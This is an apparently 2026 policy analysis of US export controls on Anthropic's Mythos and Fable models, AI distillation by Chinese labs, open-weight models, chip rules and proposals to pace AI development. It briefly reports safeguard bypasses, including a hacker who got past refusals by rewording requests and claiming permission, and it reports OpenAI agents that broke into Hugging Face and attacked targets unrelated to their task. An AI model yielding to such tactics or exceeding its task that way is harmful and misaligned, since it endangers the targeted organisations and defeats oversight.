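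Commerce could reply that distillation makes access equivalent to release, because a customer who collects enough of a model's answers can train another model with some of the same skills. Harvard Law Review compares this to object code, the form of a program that computers run. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code. The comparison seems fair to me. If anything, distillation gives away less of the original, since it produces a different model without recovering the original's weights.

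The letter's scope was also unusual. BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. It has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Lutnick cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology and a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The military-intelligence rule is a plausible reason to keep Mythos from Chinese military intelligence, but a poor one to keep Fable from an accountant in Canada. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for applying it to all foreigners.

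Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, Americans included.

Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique exposed only routine defensive work. In its own tests of other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and all of them, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the exploit. If those tests were sound, the order cut Anthropic's customers off from an ability that a Chinese model already offered.

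Commerce relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June it allowed "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (2026). On 30 June it told Anthropic that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 no longer needed a licence, even for deemed exports, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored public access to Fable the next day.

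By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flagged harmless programming requests more often. The company promised to give government testers earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.

Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, had sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Commerce lifted the order a week later without settling whether it had the power to issue it. Commerce could therefore issue a similar order for another model, and other companies have to plan for that.

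Voluntary arrangements avoid the legal question. An executive order of 2 June set up a way for AI companies to work with the government before releasing frontier models. On 26 June another American developer said it was releasing its new models to a small group of trusted partners first, at the government's request. Such a request can delay a release as effectively as a licence requirement, but only if the company agrees.

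### Measures against distillation

Michael Kratsios issued the White House memo on distillation on 23 April 2026. According to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*, the government promised to share information with AI companies, help them coordinate, work with them on ways to detect and stop distillation, and explore how to hold foreign actors accountable. The memo didn't make distillation illegal or set any penalty.

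OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already begun using the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, to share information about suspected distillation. This may be useful because an operator that loses its Claude accounts can otherwise start again with Gemini.

In a cable seen by Reuters, the State Department told American diplomats around the world to raise the complaint with foreign governments and named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026). Like Washington, other governments can't inspect Chinese training data, but they could act against resellers operating on their territory.

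Fudan University, in Shanghai, sees the campaign as an attempt to present a common technical practice as a security threat. It notes that researchers at Stanford and Berkeley also trained models on material from OpenAI's GPT models. It gives another example of a double standard: the use of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 by the American company that makes the coding tool Cursor. But that company built on weights Moonshot had published, so the comparison with outputs taken through disguised accounts is weak.

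The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on 22 April, along with two bills on chips and chipmaking equipment. All three still need votes in both chambers and the president's signature to become law.

The committee had just published an investigation into how Chinese users get around access restrictions. According to ASIS International's summary, the investigation described open-source "relay" tools that intercept requests and reroute them to American models. Developers had copied and modified two of these tools about 11,000 times. On Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, the top listings for access to American models showed 50,000 transactions, at a fraction of Anthropic's price. The committee recommended higher civil and criminal penalties, arguing that offenders treated the existing ones as a cost of doing business.

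A fine is hard to collect from a Chinese company with no American assets. Sanctions could hurt more because they can cut a company off from American customers, suppliers and investors. After Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that Washington could impose sanctions over alleged theft of intellectual property. Moonshot was planning to list its shares in Hong Kong at the time, according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), so losing American investors would have been costly. Beijing called the threats "technological bullying".

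### Does distillation break the law?

A company that catches someone distilling its model without permission can close their accounts and sue for breach of contract. It is much less clear whether distillation breaks any other law. Fudan University says no clear precedent settles whether distilling a competitor's model infringes its intellectual property.

Copyright is an awkward basis for a claim because American law protects works by human authors, and Claude's answers are mostly the work of a machine. Trade-secret law may fit better. It treats misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret but allows reverse engineering. A court would have to decide whether opening thousands of accounts under false names and then studying the answers counts as misrepresentation or reverse engineering, and whether answers that Anthropic sells to the public reveal a secret.

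A copyright case against Anthropic suggests how a court might treat training on another model's answers. In June 2025 a California court found that training on lawfully acquired books might be fair use, but let authors pursue Anthropic for downloading pirated copies. Anthropic later agreed to a proposed settlement of $1.5 billion. A court could similarly find that training on another model's answers is lawful but object to the fake accounts used to get them.

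Rozenshtein also suggests that some outputs might themselves be controlled technology under export law if they contain information necessary to develop or use controlled items, such as equipment for cyberattacks. A working exploit might qualify, but an explanation of how to fix a payroll program wouldn't. The alleged distillation campaigns mostly collected ordinary programming and reasoning answers.

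### Proposals to block Chinese models

In July President Trump threatened to block American access to Chinese models, DW reports. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* reports that administration officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models as retaliation for distillation. Another proposal would make companies liable for hosting these models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations responded with a letter opposing broad restrictions on open models, according to Lawfare.

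A government could restrict Chinese models in several ways, with very different effects:

- Banning them from government computers would protect officials' data but leave the private market alone.
- Making hosting companies liable would push the models off American cloud services, which most users need for the largest ones.
- Banning downloads would cover individuals too, but would be the hardest to enforce, because copies already exist on servers and laptops around the world.

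Commerce might use Executive Order 13873 to ban a Chinese model. The 2019 order deals with foreign adversaries' technology in American networks. Harvard Law Review considers it a poor basis for restricting Fable because it was designed for imports, but that focus makes it a better fit for a Chinese model.

One weakness is that the order relies on an emergency-powers law that doesn't let the president restrict "informational materials", a category that includes books and films. According to Harvard Law Review, Fable and its outputs arguably belong to this category, and a Chinese company could make the same argument about a file of published weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is also unclear whether weights count as speech under the First Amendment, and recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections in case they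 do.

Sanctions on Moonshot wouldn't automatically ban its published models. They could stop an American company from paying Moonshot for a faster version of Kimi, but someone who downloads the weights for free from a third party may have no dealings with Moonshot.

### Chips

The United States already requires a licence to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. Chinese developers could still rent such chips in other countries, and the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted this on 19 November 2026. Its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia,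 Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company.

BIS controls the supply of the physical chips according to how the data centre will use them, so it didn't have to claim that renting a chip is an export. A data centre that later starts serving Chinese companies also needs a licence. Data centres that were already serving them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

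"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip, scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s.

With 760 H100 chips, a developer would have very little computing power for training a frontier model. Each chip can do about 10^15 operations a second in a format that developers often use for training. At 40% of that speed, the 760 chips would need about ten years to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in the old weights rule.

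The rule's limit of 760 H100s is plenty for running a model. At 80 gigabytes of memory per chip, 19 H100s can just hold a 1.5-terabyte model, so 760 could hold up to 40 copies, or fewer once each copy's working memory is included. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule is aimed at both training and running advanced models, and mentions cyber-espionage among the dangers. But a hacking group that rents enough chips for one or two copies would be far below the limit, and the rule doesn't cover a gang from a country that isn't on the list. The rule could do much more to delay Moonshot's next model than to stop anyone from using K3.1 Pro.

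### Stolen, published and bought

The table applies each instrument to three ways a capability could spread. It assumes all the instruments are in force, though only the chip controls are.

| Instrument | Someone steals closed weights | A Chinese company publishes weights | A Chinese company buys outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 weights rule | Yes, and its security conditions make theft harder at some foreign data centres | No, publication is exempt | No, the weights never leave the server |
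| June 2026 access order | Barely; it keeps foreign employees away from the weights | No | Yes, if using a model counts as an export |
| Measures against distillation | No | Only by making the model harder to train | Yes |
| Ban on Chinese models | No, unless the thief offers the model to Americans | Yes, but only inside the United States | Only by making the resulting model less profitable |
| Chip controls | Limit how many copies the thief can run | Slow the next model, with little effect on use of this one | Limit how much the company can train on them |

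Laws against hacking and trade-secret theft already forbid an intruder from copying the weights of Fable 5, which are also those of Mythos 5, so the lack of an export rule for weights matters less in cases of theft. Such a rule would have made passing the weights on a further offence, but a licence requirement wouldn't stop a foreign intelligence service that is willing to break into Anthropic. The company's security is therefore the main protection against theft, and no export rule now sets a standard for it.

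The June order could have reduced insider risk by keeping foreign employees away from the weights. But it would have excluded some of the people who build and secure the models, and Rozenshtein warns that such a policy would make it hard for American companies to recruit the foreign researchers they depend on.

Moonshot, a Chinese company, published the weights of its own model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China, and none of the American measures could have stopped the release. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right points of control. One is the supply of chips, which matters mostly before publication. Another is the American cloud companies that host the model, though export controls aren't the obvious way to regulate them.

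Only China's government could have prevented the release directly. Its draft export controls from October come closer to covering publication than anything the United States has tried, but China has let the releases continue so far.

The third case is a company in Shanghai that buys Claude's answers through a reseller and trains its own model on them. Treating access as an export would make this illegal without a licence and require American companies to check their customers much more carefully. But Anthropic already refuses to sell Claude in China, and says this didn't stop Alibaba. A legal ban would raise the penalty for getting caught without making it easier to identify the buyer, and honest foreign customers would bear much of the burden of the extra checks.

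Measures against distillation also have to work before the Shanghai company releases its model. If it publishes the weights, American agencies can still sanction it and Anthropic can close the accounts, but a ransomware gang that has downloaded the model keeps whatever skill the model gained from those answers.

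## How is the policy debate framed, and which arguments hold up?

People describe the arrival of hacking-capable Chinese models as theft, the spread of a dangerous capability, a race, healthy competition or an excuse for American bullying. The evidence best supports calling it the spread of a dangerous capability. The other descriptions are each partly right, but their supporters often propose a remedy for one problem and expect it to solve another.

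| Description | Who uses it | What they want | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of intellectual property | American officials, Anthropic, OpenAI | Sanctions, a law against distillation, shared information | Chinese developers took outputs wrongfully and owe much of their progress to them |
| Spread of a dangerous capability | Government testing institutes and cyber agencies | Testing, early access for defenders, better basic security | Open-weight models are reaching levels that matter to attackers |
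| Race for a lasting lead | Anthropic, many in Congress | Tighter chip controls, an end to distillation | Washington can lengthen the lead, and a longer lead is safer |
| Open technology and competition | Start-ups, Nvidia, Microsoft, open-model researchers | No broad restrictions on open models | A ban would hurt American companies and barely help security |
| Hegemony and a double standard | The Chinese government, some Chinese academics | No sanctions, jointly agreed rules | American companies do the same, and security is a pretext |

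### Theft, or abuse of access?

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) makes the theft charge in its harshest form, calling distillation campaigns "systematic industrial espionage". Anthropic wants lawmakers to make clear that such campaigns are illegal, and wants American labs to share more information about them with one another and with the government.

Open-model researcher Nathan Lambert considers "distillation attack" a horrible term. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, he argues that the real offence is how some Chinese labs got the outputs, by jailbreaking models, hacking or hiding who they were. He would call those methods jailbreaking or abuse. Training on another model's outputs is standard practice. Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese open-weight ones, and the Olmo models that Lambert helped build were trained on outputs from both open and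 closed models. Elon Musk said in court that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's technology.

Lambert also gives an example of how hard it would be to define distillation in law. A lab uses GPT to write some training examples and trains a small model on them to turn PDFs into clean text. It runs the small model over a huge number of documents, then trains a new model from scratch on the cleaned text. A legal definition would have to settle whether the new model was distilled from GPT.

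He worries that a vague law would scare off American academics and small companies, while Chinese companies carried on. He has seen this with copyright, where Chinese developers of image and video models take risks that no American company will.

Lambert is right that the term covers two different things, but part of the complaint remains even when they are separated. The closed labs' terms of service generally forbid even an honest, paying customer from using the outputs to build a competing model. Lambert calls this a grey area and says the labs have mostly not enforced the rule. His own work depends on distillation, so he has a stake in the debate.

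There is fairly good evidence that Chinese developers trained on outputs from American models, but poor evidence that they owe most of their progress to it. Even a perfect remedy for theft would therefore have a limited effect, because it wouldn't affect skills that developers built themselves. It may also miss a growing share of distillation, since developers can now learn from open-weight models instead, as Lambert notes in *How distillation is used today*. For example, an American law against abusing Claude accounts doesn't apply if Xiaomi learns from GLM-5.3 with Z.ai's permission.

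### Is it pointless to restrict Mythos?

The British and American testing institutes frame the problem as dangerous skills becoming available to everyone. They have no models to sell, and they measured the skills themselves. They are mainly unsure how far results on simulated networks apply to real ones.

Some people accept their description and conclude that restricting the best models is useless. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, published on the legal site Lawfare, Uren (2026) calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". He wants governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model like Mythos 5 on their desk.

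His main example is a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The security firm OALABS obtained his working files, which showed that he often gave vague instructions and let Claude work out the rest. He was careless enough to edit his CV on a hacked server. Across more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he reworded the request, insisted that he had permission, and got what he wanted.

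Uren says the man could now do the same with Qwen 3.6 on his own machine. That is plausible but untested, and his attacks used closed models with their safeguards on. The case shows that ordinary hacking doesn't require a frontier model. Anthropic restricted Mythos because it could do harder work, such as building exploits for well-protected software. In June, open-weight models were still far behind at this work.

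Calling a restriction "moot" also confuses whether it can last with whether it does any good in the meantime. Anthropic didn't expect this one to last. According to China Books Review's *Before parity*, Amodei thought Chinese and open-source developers would replicate Mythos within six to twelve months. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about six and a half months after Mythos Preview was announced and did as well as Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges, so his forecast was about right for network attacks. The delay did some good, but less than it could have, because open-source maintainers had fixed only about one in eight of the flaws reported to them.

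By December, Uren's argument fit the spring models much better than it had in June, but it still doesn't fit GPT-6 Astra, which no open-weight model has matched. Each restriction expires after some months, but by then the labs have a stronger model to restrict. Uren's advice to improve security across government and business is sound either way, and governments can follow it while labs continue to restrict their best models.

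### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

Anthropic published *2028* on 14 May 2026, while President Trump was meeting President Xi in Beijing. The Decoder said the timing was no coincidence. The paper contains two scenarios.

In the first scenario, the US government stops chip smuggling, cuts Chinese labs off from foreign data centres and chipmaking tools, deters distillation and promotes American AI abroad. By 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. When an American lab makes an advance as large as Mythos Preview, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030, and American defenders use the time to fix vulnerabilities in their systems.

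In the second scenario, Washington does too little, and Chinese models stay only a few months behind American ones, continuing today's gap of four to six months. The Chinese army's hackers use these models to get further into critical infrastructure around the world. Cheap Chinese models running in Huawei and Alibaba data centres win over much of the developing world.

Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter controls would give America about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. To show whether that could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months, the table converts the ratio into months with the formula used earlier to estimate the lag. It uses the same illustrative growth rates for effective compute at the frontier and assumes that distillation, where it continues, triples a Chinese developer's effective compute.

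| Frontier's yearly growth | Lag if distillation continues | Lag if distillation stops |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 10 months | 18 months |
| 10 times | 7 months | 12 months |
| 20 times | 5 months | 10 months |

On these rough numbers, Anthropic's lower figure is plausible, but only if Washington ends distillation almost completely. So far the labs' safeguards have slowed Moonshot and reportedly led it to turn to Google's and Meta's models instead. A lead of 24 months would require a compute ratio of at least 25 to one, even at the slowest growth rate in the table.

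Anthropic also argues that a close race makes AI less safe, because companies rush their releases and governments hesitate to regulate. As evidence of weak Chinese safety practices, it notes that only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of last year. In a CAISI test with a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

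These figures show that Chinese safeguards were poor, but they don't show that a narrow gap was the cause. Even though the gap stayed narrow after May, OpenAI slowed Astra's development because of its hacking ability, Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights, and Moonshot filtered its training data, though the two Chinese measures were weak.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that America can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination when factories, energy and alliances matter too.

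The advantage of being first is easier to identify in hacking than in military power in general. A government that has a model like Mythos first can find flaws nobody else knows about and use them before anyone writes a patch. Anthropic makes this point about Mythos Preview, and it is a good reason not to want the Chinese government to get there first. However, it only supports a lead long enough for defenders to find and fix the flaws, and it doesn't show that this takes two years.

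Anthropic has a lot of money at stake. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company has been boasting of a $30 trillion potential market. Measures that slow cheap Chinese competitors would help Anthropic, whatever else they achieve.

### The start-ups' letter and the industry's

The most organized opposition came in July, after reports that the government might ban Chinese models. The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back* reports that nearly 200 American start-ups in the new Little Tech Association wrote to Trump and other officials on 22 July, asking for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban. Suhail Doshi, a founder and member of the association, predicted that a ban would instantly kill hundreds of companies and be "great for Anthropic".

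Two days later, a group of much larger companies released a letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its signatories argue that open weights lower costs, keep customers from depending on one supplier and give defenders tools comparable to those of attackers. They want to keep distillation legal and deal with unlawful extraction separately. This is close to Lambert's position, and Interconnects AI is among the signatories. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reports that 235 companies had signed by early August.

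OpenAI and Google signed the letter too. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined. Anthropic published a reply three days after the letter's date, in which Amodei wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and agreed that targeted legal and commercial measures were the right answer to distillation.

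The two sides disagreed less than the coverage suggested. The Next Web wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had pushed hardest for curbs on Chinese models. That may be true of chips and distillation, but it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's signature. Even the ban was uncertain, since a White House official called the reports "baseless speculation".

The start-ups' claim that a ban would do little for security holds up well, because criminals and foreign governments would ignore a ban. Amodei makes the same argument, saying that bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. His agreement is more credible than most because a ban would have protected Anthropic from competition.

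Doshi's figure of "hundreds" is a guess. Start-ups could switch to American open models or pay for closed ones, although many would end up with something worse or more expensive. Lambert thinks there is no immediate substitute for the Chinese models, and that building one and winning users would take at least six months.

The claim that openness makes AI safer has less support. *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026) cites Hugging Face, which defended itself with GLM-5.2 after an OpenAI agent broke into its systems. This shows that an open model can help a defender, but not that defenders gain more than attackers, who get the same model on the same day. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely, and worries especially about biology, where a weapon could be quick to make but a defence would take years.

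The signatories' comparison with open-source software is also weaker than it looks. A programmer can read source code to see what it does, but nobody can read three trillion weights that way. Maintainers who fix a flaw in a program can send users an update, whereas an attacker can keep using an old copy of an open-weight model after its developer improves the safeguards.

Many of the signatories also have commercial interests. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, Microsoft and Amazon rent out the servers, and Y Combinator, which signed both letters, invests in start-ups that want cheap AI. OpenAI and Google are harder to explain, since they sell closed models, but they gave up little by signing because the letter doesn't oblige anyone to publish anything. Fortune (2026) reports that the day before the letter was dated, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, repeatedly told reporters that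 he believed in access, without directly opposing a ban.

### Beijing's charge of hegemony

China's Ministry of Commerce called the American threats of sanctions "a classic case of hegemonic behavior in the AI sphere", in CSET's translation. It cited the start-ups' letter as proof that American industry disagreed with its own government. Fudan University makes the argument at greater length, saying that Washington uses security to exclude competitors and uses "unilaterally defined" red lines to preserve its dominance.

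The accusation of a double standard is partly right. Fudan quotes Musk's reaction to Anthropic's February report: "How dare they steal the stuff Anthropic stole from human coders??" Musk's later admission about xAI is better evidence. It involves an American company training on a closed American competitor's outputs, yet the agencies' September advisory accused only Chinese companies. The comparison is still incomplete, because nobody has publicly accused xAI of using tens of thousands of fake accounts.

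Beijing is also right that many Americans want to keep China behind. Anthropic writes openly about locking in a lead. A White House spokesperson said the administration was investing to widen the technological gap with the rest of the world, according to Huanqiu's *致信总统表达立场，坚持要用中国模型，美初创企业反对搞涉中国AI禁令* (2026), a Chinese report on the start-ups' letter.

There is still evidence that the danger is real. Britain's AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro could break into simulated company networks, and it has reported stronger hacking ability in American models. China's draft export controls from October would require licenses for AI tools that help discover vulnerabilities, so the Chinese government evidently believes such tools can be dangerous.

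### Where the remedies get in each other's way

Amodei's July statement separates two fears that American politicians often treat as one. He is most worried that an authoritarian state will build the most powerful AI, whether or not the model is open. The worst case could be a model that a Chinese lab trains in secret and gives only to the army and security services. His second fear is misuse by criminals and terrorists, for which open weights matter a great deal, whichever country the model comes from.

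If American pressure persuaded Chinese developers to stop publishing weights, it would help against criminals but not against the Chinese state. Ransomware gangs could no longer download new models for free, which is what the testing institutes would want. The Chinese army could still use those models, while AISI, American start-ups and hospital security teams would lose the ability to download and study them.

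If Kevin Xu is right that distillation holds Chinese labs back, punishing the practice would lengthen the American lead for a while but might shorten it later. Chinese labs already do plenty of original work, so the risk is probably smaller than Xu suggests, but it still matters if the goal is a lead that lasts for years.

Chip controls conflict less with the other aims. They slow work on a Chinese developer's next model whether the developer learns from Claude or from its own experiments, and whether or not it publishes the weights. Their main drawbacks are strained relations with China and lost chip sales.

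### Would a slowdown hand China the lead?

Willison reports that on 28 July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, saying companies must slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that in six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet's infrastructure.

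Amodei's plan has three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with employee-like access, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and speed limits, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger, and that a coordinated slowdown would not give up the American lead.

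In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) sided with Trump against the plan. Whether Leavy is right depends on how much Chinese developers would slow down too. In the earlier example, the leader has a score of 100, the follower is six months behind at 93, both gain 14 points a year, and the dangerous level is 114.

| Who slows down | Leader reaches 114 | Follower reaches 114 |
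|---|---|---|
| Neither | 12 months | 18 months |
| Leader by half | 24 months | 18 months |
| Leader by half, follower by a quarter | 24 months | 24 months |
| Both by half | 24 months | 36 months |

If only the leader slows down, the follower reaches the capability first, just six months later than the leader would have. In general, a slowdown by American labs alone can't delay a capability's first appearance by more than the lag. A slowdown longer than the lag would also remove defenders' head start, because a downloadable model would arrive before any lab had a closed one to offer them. Leavy's objection is therefore a good one against a large slowdown by American labs alone.

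Chinese progress depends partly on American progress, through distillation and copied methods. *America First* argues that pacing American labs would probably slow open models elsewhere too, and that labs could slow their public releases without slowing their internal work as much. The paper acknowledges that this is speculation. In the example, the follower would have to slow by more than a quarter for the leader to stay ahead, and nobody has measured whether it would slow that much.

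Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives America a tenfold advantage in compute and puts the cost of concrete safety demands at perhaps 1% to 2%. If a rule reduced a lab's effective compute by 2%, the formula for the lag gives a delay of less than a week. Ordinary safety rules, such as testing and outside evaluation, would therefore be very unlikely to end America's lead. This estimate doesn't apply to a deliberate slowdown, which is supposed to cause a longer delay.

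*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) turns the proposals into an outline for legislation that includes risk assessments, audits and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. Amodei still rejects a complete stop because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants to keep export controls while seeking an agreement with China.

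Karpf agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic is currently winning, and the leading company has less to lose than its competitors if everyone slows down. This is a reason to have governments set the pace, but it doesn't show whether the pace should be slower.

### What could Washington and Beijing agree on?

After the May summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". Taken literally, this would mean no longer publishing the weights of the most capable models, since any nonstate group can obtain a published model. China confirmed only that the two leaders had agreed on a dialogue between governments.

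*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes several designs for the talks. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that place some limits on Chinese AI development and modest limits on American capabilities. The analyst Paul Triolo proposes a crisis mechanism with red lines for AI-enabled hacking, model theft and use by third parties. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment favours "parallel" action, in which each country does what it considers sensible and tells the other what it is doing.

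MacCarthy and Schonander prefer something close to Sheehan's version. They want technical experts from both countries to compare how they test models for hacking and other risks, without bargaining. The experts could also discuss how to make open models more secure, which neither country has worked out. But MacCarthy and Schonander warn against pressing China to restrict open models, because Beijing would see this as an attempt to hold back its industry. They also reject trading chips for restraint.

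Amodei is more ambitious. In his July statement, he calls for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and says the tests would have to be global to work. He thinks China might join because it too would suffer from an AI-made biological weapon.

Some worry instead that Washington will give too much away. China Books Review argues that America should neither rush to exploit its temporary lead nor cooperate too early, given China's record of espionage and of planting cyberweapons in advance. That record is a good reason not to share Mythos itself with Chinese institutions, and Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. It is a weaker reason to avoid comparing testing methods with them, although even those methods can reveal what a model can attack.

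So far, the US and Chinese governments have agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents. They made the decision at a summit in Washington in September, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) reports that Chinese state media confirmed it. The hotline could help if an AI agent attacked a power company and each government suspected the other, but it would not stop anyone from releasing a capable model online.

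Cheating on a US-China agreement about publishing models would be obvious, because anyone can see when a company puts weights online. Most other AI agreements would be harder to check, since neither country can easily see what the other trains in secret. The two governments could start small, for instance by each asking its own companies to test new models for hacking ability and give defenders a few months with the strongest ones before release. China's draft export controls suggest that it is already considering rules of its own, so this needn't look like a concession to Washington.

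The Chinese government would still have to accept harm to companies that depend on open release to win foreign users. The American government would have to accept that the agreement covers only criminals and other outsiders. Both governments' own hackers could keep using the unreleased models.
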